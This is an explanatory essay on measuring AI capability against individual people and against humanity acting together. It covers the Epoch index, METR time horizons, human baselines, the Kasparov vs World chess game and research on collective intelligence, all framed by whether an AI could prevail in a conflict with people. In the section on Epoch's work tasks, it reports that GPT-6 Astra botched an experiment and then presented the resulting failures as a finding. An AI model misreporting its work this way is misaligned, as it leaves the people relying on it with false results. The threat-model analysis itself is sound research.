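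A single dimension among AI models is therefore compatible with a jagged profile, in which a model is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Factor analysis uses the differences between the test-takers in a table, and the test-takers in Epoch's table are models. Lewis thinks that a common axis works for people because human brains are similar to one another, and for language models because they are also similar to one another, but that the two axes correlate poorly. Comparing a person with a model would require human scores on the same benchmarks, and even then one number might not describe both.

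The factor can also miss abilities that matter in a conflict. If every model fails a test completely, the test doesn't distinguish them and contributes almost nothing to the index. Benchmarks also don't measure how a model performs against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses, as the program that beat KataGo did. A high index value is therefore mainly evidence that a model will do well on other ordinary benchmarks.

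Two models with similar overall scores on the index can still differ in particular subjects, for which Epoch calculates separate versions. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematical version, a record at the time, but 164 on the software engineering version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone choosing a model for programming by overall score would have picked Astra, which led Fable 166 to 164.

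Epoch has also compared models on work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In the October 2026 round, which had eleven tasks, reviewers judged the work as they would a human colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would be content to hand over a task at 100 per cent, but at 65 per cent it would reject the work or send it back, and the missing 35 per cent may include the hardest parts. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a discovery about the models.

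These two models scored close together on both the index and the work tasks. In November, Hong (2026) tested their successors and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The successors were roughly tied at the top of the index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent.

The index's own equation can convert this 17-point difference into index points. Going from 65 to 82 per cent would take about 4 index points if the work tasks were a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and about 11 if they were as shallow as WeirdML. A gap of 4 could be within the uncertainty of a rough tie, but 11 would be a serious miss. The result may also be partly luck, since with eleven tasks, complete success instead of complete failure on two would move the average by 18 points.

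Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the pair in the opposite order in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. Both results can be right, because the index averages over many kinds of task, and two models with equal values can each be clearly better at different work.

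Unlike the index, Epoch's work tasks are scored on a scale that includes a human standard, which helps when comparing AI with people. None of the six models in the November round met that standard. Fable 5.2 was 18 points short of full marks and GPT-6.2 Astra was 35 short, although their index values were nearly equal.

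## Placing people on the same scale as AI models

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not include people. Adding them looks easy, because a group of people who have taken some of the same benchmarks can be entered as another row in the table of scores, and the index's equation will then give the group a number. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a 2026 General-Purpose AI Policy Lab study named after the paper behind the index, does this with other researchers' published scores.

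The Lab sorted those scores into four categories of test-taker. Average people are crowd workers and other non-specialists. Skilled generalists have an advanced education in some other field. Domain experts mostly have or are working towards a PhD in the subject of the test, and top performers are people such as olympiad medallists. A few more rows are for "committees", which are majority votes or pooled team results.

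### Average people above experts

With all 38 benchmarks included, average people came out as more capable than either skilled generalists or domain experts.

For example, suppose AI models find a picture puzzle and a chemistry exam equally hard, and both have a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. Average people score 95 per cent on the puzzle but haven't taken the exam. Chemists score 80 per cent on the exam but haven't tried the puzzle. The equation puts average people at 4.9 and chemists at 3.4.

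Filling in the table would correct the order. If the chemists scored 97 per cent on the puzzle and the average people scored 25 per cent on the exam, the best-fitting values would be about 4.0 for the chemists and 2.4 for the average people. But the missing scores produce the wrong order only because AI has a jagged profile. The puzzle has a high difficulty because models fail it, although people find it easy. If models found it easy too, its difficulty might be −1, and the average people's score of 95 per cent would put them at 1.9, well below the chemists, even with half of the table still empty.

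Even with complete data, a single value would not capture the jaggedness of human abilities. A value of 2.4 predicts that average people score 60 per cent on both tests, but they score 95 and 25. No other value fits better, because the two tests have the same difficulty and any value therefore predicts the same score on both.

The real table had both problems. Most of the scores for average people came from common-sense tests that researchers had designed to be trivial for people and hard for AI. Skilled generalists had mostly taken difficult science exams such as GPQA Diamond, on which they scored 22 per cent. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried filling some gaps by hand, giving generalists and experts 100 per cent wherever average people had scored above 90 per cent. Most of the expert groups then moved back above average people, but average people still ranked too high. The Lab attributes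 the remaining error to having no scores for average people on the hardest tests.

For its main analysis, the Lab removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people, including ARC-AGI, and the results then followed the expected order. The values below use an older version of the index, on which GPT-5, then the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81.

| Group | Value | When leading models passed it |
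|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet, at the time of the study |
| Top performers | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The Lab had a good reason for removing those eight tests, since a single scale makes sense only where people and models find the same things hard. But people had their clearest lead on those tests, so removing them was bound to lower people's position relative to models. The dates in the table therefore apply to technical and scientific tests, and are little guide to "human level" in general. One reader objected that models can't have passed average people in any ordinary sense, since average people still have jobs. The Lab replied that real experts had sat these tests and scored worse than leading models, and that it had not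 claimed more than that.

The distances between the groups are even less reliable than their order. Top performers appear to be 1.99 above experts, exactly as far as experts are above average people. But the top performers' position is based on two scores of 90 per cent, one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and one from the best player at GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. The 95 per cent interval for the Lab's forecast, May 2027 to March 2028, does not account for any uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale.

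### Four skills in place of one

In August 2026 the Lab tried again with four abilities for every test-taker. Each benchmark has four weights, one for each ability, as well as a difficulty and a floor for guessing (25 per cent on an exam with four options). If the abilities are *θ*, the weights *a*, the difficulty *d* and the floor *g*, then

expected score = *g* + (1 − *g*) × σ(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *d*)

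Because the model has four separate skills, average people can be good at one and bad at another, so scoring 95 per cent on puzzles and 25 per cent on chemistry is no longer a contradiction. The Lab fitted the model first and then named each skill after the benchmarks that depended almost entirely on it. There are nine human groups because the Lab split off two groups of high-school students and added committees at three levels.

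| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with the nine human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, all abstract or visual puzzles | Above average people, close to skilled generalists, below the rest |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous chemistry and biology | Above all nine |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval, all long tasks | Above some lower groups, level with skilled generalists |
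| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old question sets | Below all nine |

The last row is an artefact of missing data, because nobody has run those old tests on a model released since mid-2024. The models that were tested mostly scored around 90 per cent.

The models have a large lead on the science axis. On the hazardous chemistry test, the best model scored 81 per cent, while PhDs in the relevant field scored 43 per cent. The Lab doubts that this lead has much to do with doing science, since every model since 2023 scores above every human group on this axis. The tests reward recall across a whole field, which no specialist has. If recent trends continue in a straight line, the best models will match domain experts on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and pass top performers by mid-2028. On the same assumption, they will pass committees of experts on agentic work by mid-2027.

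These positions depend heavily on the Lab's assumptions. Scores fill only 6 per cent of the table, about six for each test-taker, and many different arrangements of abilities and weights fit so few scores equally well. With no further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. The runs still disagreed after the Lab required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, and committees to be at least as good as their members, which isn't always true of real committees. All the runs produced the same four axes only when the Lab also assumed that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last.

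Because the Lab ruled out the first study's wrong order in advance, the order of the human groups is no longer a finding, though their positions relative to the models still are. When the Lab hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, the four-axis model did far better than a single index, which supports using four axes.

Even with every assumption in place, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, on average 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis and 0.7 higher on fluid intelligence. If those four runs are right, models will soon have passed every human group at agentic work, but the best models are still worse than average people at abstract puzzles. Both placements fit the scores equally well. The six-to-four split doesn't make the more common placement 60 per cent likely, because a run's result can depend on its starting point.

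The instability is worst on the agentic axis because the list of human scores has none for the three benchmarks that define it. People's agentic ability has to be estimated from a few tests that are only partly agentic, such as OSWorld, where computer science students operated unfamiliar software and scored 72 per cent. Unfortunately, this axis is also the closest to what an AI would have to do in a conflict.

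The equation also lets a strong skill make up for a weak one, because it adds the four together. The Lab tried a version in which a benchmark needs all its skills at once, but the calculation never converged. A compromise between the two converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. With 94 per cent of the table missing, these results are only weak evidence that skills compensate for one another. Whether they do matters a good deal for judging if an AI could win despite a serious weakness.

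### Rating the questions instead of the test-takers

Another approach rates a question's difficulty by what it demands, regardless of who can answer it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) contains 18 rubrics for these demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or keeping track of what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks, and people checked a sample. The result is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

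One of their examples is a classic test for children, in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Saying where Sally will look might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for arithmetic. After a model has answered the whole set, it gets an ability on each dimension. This is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, provided that nothing else in the question is harder. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should then fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, and the second dimension explains why. Here a strength does not make up for a weakness, which is the opposite of what the Policy Lab's four-axis equation assumes. (For serious predictions Zhou and colleagues train a separate program on the ratings. It beat the alternatives they tried, most clearly on benchmarks it had not seen.)

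A model's profile doesn't depend on which other models take the test, whereas adding a model or benchmark can shift the whole Epoch index. The levels also have meanings a reader can check. On the knowledge scales, for example, level 3 is roughly high school and level 5 is graduate study. As a rule of thumb, the rubrics were meant to have about a tenth as many people reach each level as the one below, but nobody had checked this against human results, so the levels aren't tied to how many people can reach them.

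*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) aims to put people and AI models on the same scale. It defines a question's level as −log(*p*), where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. With base-10 logarithms, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

No one has tested a random sample of humanity, so the estimates of *p* come from language models. One prompt contains a question from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, about working out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. Given that 19 per cent of the pupils got it right, the model has to estimate what percentage of all living people would, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and illness.

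The true answer is unknown, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on a smaller problem. They gave the language models the results of one subgroup, such as the younger test-takers, and asked them to estimate the results of the full sample. On ICAR, a set of short reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points. Using the subgroup's results unchanged as the estimate would have given an error of about 7 points.

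On TIMSS, a school test of mathematics and science that dozens of countries take, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results, so by that measure using the language models made things worse. The TIMSS result is more worrying because its pupils differ by country, and extrapolating from any sample to the whole world mostly means accounting for differences between countries. ICAR's original sample, by comparison, was about three-quarters American and had an average age of 26.

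If the estimates are roughly right, the original levels were very uneven. Each step up a level cuts the share of people who can answer a question by a factor of about 17 for attention but only about 5 for knowledge. Three steps would then leave one person in 4,900 for attention and one in 130 for knowledge. For verbal comprehension and spatial reasoning, going up a level made almost no difference. For understanding other minds, harder levels even appeared slightly easier, probably because there were too few hard questions. After correcting for the uneven levels, Romero and colleagues find that AI models rank higher relative to people on knowledge than on the other abilities.

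The world population is also an odd comparison group. It includes babies and people with dementia, so "human level" is easier to reach than it would be if the comparison were with healthy, educated adults. The scale also lacks human data at the levels that matter for the argument about superintelligence. With about eight billion people alive, nobody is expected to manage anything above level 10 in base 10, so human results can't show how much harder level 12 is.

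The Policy Lab also analysed ADeLe, but judged extending the results to the world population too fragile to use. It instead used TIMSS results from 13- and 14-year-olds to define a hypothetical pupil who correctly answers every question that at least a fifth of real pupils got right, which makes this pupil more consistent than real ones. Leading models overtook the hypothetical pupil in 2023 and 2024 on every ability the Lab could compare. Their current lead is hard to measure with ADeLe because none of its questions is rated above level 5, which the best models have already exceeded.

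### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

One of ADeLe's 18 ratings, called volume, is the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to answer the question. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had already based a measure on human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes to complete a two-hour task.

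METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the index's equation with the logarithm of *t* in place of difficulty, so the scale has a familiar unit, time.

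In May 2026 METR put the best public models at a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). At 80 per cent reliability the horizon was only about an hour and a half. Extending the curve from those two figures, the models would complete a 24-hour task about 39 per cent of the time, and their horizon would be about 27 minutes at 90 per cent reliability and 44 seconds at 99 per cent. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. The 44-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows how much the 12-hour horizon depends on accepting a 50 per cent success rate.

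The 50 per cent success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, which is another example of the jagged profile.

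Equal multiples of time horizon also don't represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In this analysis, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

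### Tasks that nobody has been timed on

As models improve, METR needs longer tasks, and it is harder to measure how long people take to complete them. A horizon estimates the task length at which a model's success turns into failure, so the test must include tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had few such tasks left for the newest models. Since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Timing long tasks is expensive because it means paying a professional for days, and the professional may not finish. METR therefore has no reliable time for some tasks and uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check instead.

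Leaving out failed attempts causes a related problem. Suppose two people finish a task in 4 and 9 hours, and three others give up after 10. The geometric mean of the successes is 6 hours, even though most people needed more than 10. METR leaves failures out because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting them would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Who METR happened to hire is a bigger source of uncertainty. If its times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be from about 5 to 28 hours.

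The estimated speed of progress was much more robust, because an error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change how fast the horizon doubles. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. But if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the trend would be wrong too. Only METR's unpublished data could show whether this happened.

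The standard horizon does not compare AI with people, because it uses a fixed 50 per cent success rate and people fail long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which an AI still succeeds more often than METR's human testers. This is closer to what a capability gap should measure, but the results are extremely unstable. A follow-up is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is about 845,000 years. But if properly motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the same method gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes.

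The reason is that the two curves are nearly parallel. They become straight lines if we plot the logarithm of the odds of success against *x*, where *x* is 1 for a ten-minute task, 2 for a hundred-minute task and so on. If the AI's line is 3 − *x* and the human line is 2 − 0.9*x*, they cross at *x* = 10, or about 19,000 years. If people did slightly better, succeeding at 92 per cent of one-minute tasks instead of 88, their line would be 2.5 − 0.9*x* and the crossing would move to *x* = 5, or 69 days. At the first crossing, both sides would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts, so the "longest task at which AI is better" is one that both would almost always fail.

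Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In November METR added to its set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon works best when a program can check whether the task is done, and much of what matters in a conflict can't be checked that way.

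The horizon also seems to shrink on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal use of AI with estimates of METR's horizon for the same models. At 80 per cent success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived those estimates from the Epoch index instead of METR's tests, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but only an enormous error in that conversion would close the gap. METR also notes that its human testers come to a task with no background, like a new contractor, so an employee who already knows the project would often be much faster.

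### How firm the human scores are

All of these measures need human results, and most benchmarks don't include any. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, found a human baseline in 146 papers and none in 305. In *Position* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues assessed 115 human baselines against a checklist based on measurement theory. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI, even though claims of "superhuman" performance depend on them. Common faults include small samples of whoever was available, people and models answering different questions, and no statement of uncertainty.

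Many human scores on the Policy Lab's list come from very few people or depend on how the test was made or scored. The score for average people on VPCT comes from three volunteers, and the one for skilled generalists on a hard mathematics test comes from a single computer science student who did not especially like mathematics. The 80 per cent score for a committee of finance experts on PRBench is the rate at which the experts agreed with each other. Skilled generalists scored slightly below chance on GPQA Diamond because its makers kept only questions that most non-experts had got wrong.

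The labels for groups of people are also inconsistent between the Lab's first and second studies. The first study classes the olympiad medallist as a top performer, while the second classes the medallist as a domain expert. The first assigns an estimated score of 90 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam, to domain experts, and the second assigns it to high-school students.

These choices can shift the results by more than the gaps being measured. The first study lists two groups of PhD-level experts who took GPQA Diamond, one scoring 81 per cent and the other 70. If the test had a slope of 1, this difference would be 0.63 on the Lab's scale, more than twice GPT-5's lead of 0.27 over domain experts.

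On that evidence, we can't safely say that AI passed experts in a particular month, or that it matches skilled generalists at agentic work. Conclusions based on larger differences are safer. Better sampling of experts is unlikely to raise their score on a chemistry test from 43 per cent to 81, although more time or a library might. A poor sample also doesn't explain why people found the common-sense puzzles so easy when models were failing them.

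Nearly all these scores also come from people working alone, often for an hour or less. Most committee scores combine separate results. Average people score 77 per cent on ARC-AGI, and a "committee" of them scores 98 per cent. The committee's score counts every task that at least two members solved on their own. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the Lab counted every problem solved by at least one of several competing teams. The teams had about 40 people in total, with four and a half hours and internet access, and their combined score was 35 per cent.

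## Kasparov against the World, and how to rate a collective

Thousands of people played chess as a group against Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, in a game that began on 21 June 1999. Anyone with an internet connection could join the World Team, which played Black and chose each move by vote, at about a day per move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had put more effort into the game than into any other.

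Microsoft, which hosted the game, counted more than 50,000 voters, but far fewer voted on any one move. Microsoft's figure for a typical turn was 6,000 to 10,000 (Salon, 1999). *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) puts it at about 5,000. Four young players advised the voters: Etienne Bacrot, 16, Florin Felecan, 19, Irina Krush, 15, and Elisabeth Pähtz, 14. Each recommended a move, but voters could choose any other. Between 90 and 95 per cent of voters saw only the advisers' recommendations. The rest used an online forum, where 10 to 20 people became the regular, respected analysts.

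### How the World Team played

Krush became the most important adviser, though she was not the strongest. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) describes how she found a new idea on an old pocket chess set before Black's tenth move. She e-mailed Pähtz that she would propose it, and it narrowly won the vote. Kasparov called it a great move.

She then began organising everybody else's work. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, describes the public "analysis tree" she built, a branching record of possible moves and replies with the best arguments for each. It stopped people from repeating each other's work. Grandmasters began sending her their ideas, including Alexander Khalifman, who won the FIDE world championship during the game. From move 10 to move 50 the voters always chose the move Krush recommended, once against the unanimous advice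 of the other three.

Both sides were teams that used chess engines. Volunteers ran engines for the World Team, and Kasparov had the program Deep Junior as well as human helpers. He also read the World Team's forum throughout the game, so he knew what his opponents were thinking.

After 50 moves Kasparov had a queen and one pawn, the World Team had a queen and two pawns, and the game should have been a draw. At move 51 a move that the forum thought inferior narrowly won the vote, which some people claimed to have rigged. Microsoft replied that this was impossible, but a team member, Martin Sims, then single-handedly produced 5 per cent of the vote for a queen sacrifice. At move 58 an e-mail failure delayed Krush's recommendation, and the vote went instead to a move that the forum knew would lose quickly. Krush resigned as an adviser. On the next turn the voters chose to give away their queen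 in protest, but Microsoft threw out the result because of ballot stuffing. The World Team resigned on 22 October, after Deep Junior had found a forced checkmate.

The late e-mail did not decide the game, because Black was already lost. Computers have since worked out the correct result of every position with so few pieces, and these results show that Black's decisive mistake came at move 54. The disputed choices at moves 51 and 52 had still left a draw. At move 54 Krush and much of the forum, the best-organised part of the team, favoured a losing pawn move, and the voters chose it. The other three advisers all recommended queen moves that would have held the draw.

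### What rating the crowd had

The World Team can't be rated from a single defeat, because under the Elo formula a player who scores nothing could be any number of points below the opponent. But crowds have also played other champions. Anatoly Karpov beat one decisively in 1996. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Magnus Carlsen beat a crowd of Norwegians in 2014 and Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024. In 2025 Carlsen drew with a crowd of more than 143,000.

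Including Kasparov's game, the crowds scored half a point from five games, which corresponds to a gap of about 380 rating points. Champions like these are rated around 2800, so a crowd would be rated about 2400, the level of an international master. But one more draw would have raised the estimate to about 2560, and a defeat in 2025 would have left no estimate. The five crowds also had different members, advisers and rules.

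The members' own ratings aren't enough to determine how strong the World Team was. Nielsen points out that its average member was vastly weaker than Kasparov, and that even its strongest contributors were weaker. One of Nielsen's readers, a strong player, replied that the average is irrelevant, because a team of Kasparov and twenty beginners who did whatever he told them would have a very low average rating but would play like Kasparov.

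The same reader put Kasparov about 150 points above Khalifman and 300 to 400 above Krush. Under the Elo formula, those gaps imply expected scores against Kasparov of about 0.30 for Khalifman and 0.09 to 0.15 for Krush. The reader thought that three grandmasters rated 2500, analysing together with a day per move, would be favourites against Kasparov. This is only a guess, but there is a good reason for it, since a day per move lets people consult books and move the pieces around while they think, which removes much of a champion's advantage. Ratings from ordinary games are therefore a poor guide to how well either side would play at that speed.

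Voting also changes the strength of a group. Suppose 5,000 people vote in a position with 30 legal moves. If half of them choose at random, each move gets about 83 of their votes. If the others split evenly between two sensible moves, each of those gets 1,250 more, and the random votes make no difference. On one move in 1999, 2.4 per cent of the votes were for illegal moves, and they did no harm.

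This works only if people make different mistakes. If 101 people choose between two moves, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If the position is deceptive and each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. Carlsen's opponents nearly made this kind of mistake. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that on move five, 35 per cent of them voted for a move that loses a piece for nothing. It came second by 700 votes, in a game that averaged about 16,000 votes per move.

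People who predicted how the crowds would do underestimated them. Chess.com, which hosted Carlsen's game, predicted that he would win easily, according to LatestLY's *Chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen is forced into a draw*. One of the voters in 1999 was certain that Kasparov would easily beat the World Team, because most people would simply follow advisers who were weaker than Kasparov. The voter did not account for the forum and Krush's tree, which no rating list includes.

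### Measuring the ability of groups directly

Psychologists have tried to measure groups the way they measure individuals. People's scores on mental tests share a general factor, as AI models' benchmark scores do. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for a similar factor, called *c*, in 699 people who worked in groups of two to five.

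In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip. One factor explained 43 per cent of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next explained 18 per cent. Each group then played draughts against a computer. The correlation between *c* and the draughts result was 0.52, compared with 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the cleverest member's. A second study of 152 groups found a factor of about the same size. Groups had a higher *c* if their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and if they shared the talking more equally.

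If this is right, members' test scores are a poor guide to their group's ability. But with only 40 groups, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.47, and a correlation of 0.52 with anything from 0.25 to 0.72. These ranges overlap, so members' intelligence could matter nearly as much as *c*.

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and concluded that the factor explains very little of the performance on many of the tasks. The correlations Woolley and colleagues published for their first study illustrate this. Squaring each task's correlation with *c* gives the share of its variation that *c* explains.

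| Group task | Correlation with *c* | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 0.86 | 74% |
| Typing | 0.80 | 64% |
| Planning a shopping trip | 0.66 | 44% |
| Moral reasoning | 0.42 | 18% |
| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 14% |

The reported 43 per cent is an average that combines two tasks that *c* describes well with two that it hardly describes. Crede and Howardson also suspected that some groups weren't trying. A group that isn't trying does badly at everything, which makes unrelated tasks look related. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018) that the data do not support this explanation.

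The most worrying evidence is that Woolley's associates reproduced the factor every time they tried, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. This comes from *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), which reviewed 19 samples, only seven of them from researchers unconnected with Woolley. The average correlation between *c* and performance on later group tasks was 0.26, so *c* explained about 7 per cent of the variation. Yet members' average IQ predicted performance even less well in the studies that measured it, with a correlation of 0.06, although older research on group performance had put that figure at 0.28.

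Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. They found strong support for a general factor, *c*, which predicted performance on tasks outside the original tests. How a group worked together was about twice as important as its members' skill in predicting *c*, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). The sample is much larger than earlier ones, but the concern about independence remains because Woolley is one of the researchers.

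Two of that team have since refined the claim. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed the same number of studies and groups. They found that a model with one general factor above three narrower ones, for memory, attention and reasoning, fitted better than the alternatives, and that it fitted best in established groups.

The kind of task may matter more than the number of factors. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which the single factor appeared on tasks with one correct solution but not on ambiguous tasks with many acceptable answers. Politics and war consist largely of ambiguous tasks, so a group's score on puzzles may be a poor predictor of how it would do in a conflict.

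Even a perfectly reliable *c* would not give humanity a rating. It ranks groups of two to five people against one another, and these studies don't show how ability changes as a group grows to thousands or billions. Factor analysis also needs many groups to compare, and there is only one humanity.

### From any person to everyone together

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes two levels of intellectual ability that a growing AI would pass. The lower is that of a typical adult with the information and technology available in a developed country, and the higher is that of all humanity combined. He reserves "strong superintelligence" for a system vastly beyond the higher level.

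The distance between these levels could be very large. Kasparov was better than every member of the World Team, but he nearly had to settle for a draw against them as a team. Similarly, an AI could be better than every person at every task and still be weaker than people working together.

"Combined" is hard to define because abilities don't simply add up. If 5,000 people each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99 per cent. The group benefits only if it can tell which answer is right. In mathematics it often can, since checking a proof is usually easier than finding it. But at move 54, three advisers recommended moves that would have drawn, and the World Team chose a fourth recommendation, which lost.

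Pilgrim, Mann and Biro (2025) write in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* that a collective has more sensory information, memory, processing power and ways to act than an individual. Any total of humanity's resources would have to include at least its knowledge, equipment and institutions.

People's knowledge overlaps, so a thousand doctors know far less than a thousand times as much medicine as one doctor. Laboratories, computers and factories are easier to count, but their value depends on having people who can operate them. Institutions determine how much of this knowledge and equipment anyone can use. In 1999 the forum and the analysis tree let the World Team use what its members knew, and without them the same people would have played much weaker chess. A list of humanity's members and possessions would not show this difference.

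The total also depends on the time available. The World Team had 18 hours to vote on each move. In a blitz game with three minutes for each player and two extra seconds per move, a player who makes 60 moves has an average of five seconds for each. The World Team could not have held a vote in that time, so it would have had no strength at blitz. Any group that has to consult its members loses strength as the deadline gets shorter, and a large group usually loses it sooner than a small one.

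A curve therefore describes humanity's combined ability better than a single level does, because that ability varies with the time available to respond. Many people spent more than a decade sequencing the human genome, but far fewer could help against a computer attack that lasted an hour. An AI could be well below humanity's combined ability on a problem that takes ten years and well above it on one that takes an afternoon.

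### When the human side has AI too

People's tools now include AI systems, so the human side becomes more capable as AI improves. Bostrom avoided this difficulty by fixing both of his levels to humanity as it was in 2014. Fixed levels are useful for describing an AI's growth, but in a real conflict people would use the tools available at the time.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether people with AI do at least as well as either alone. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

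People and AI together did better than people alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong moments. In an experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Combinations also did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, than on tasks that involved choosing between options, though few of the experiments tested creative tasks.

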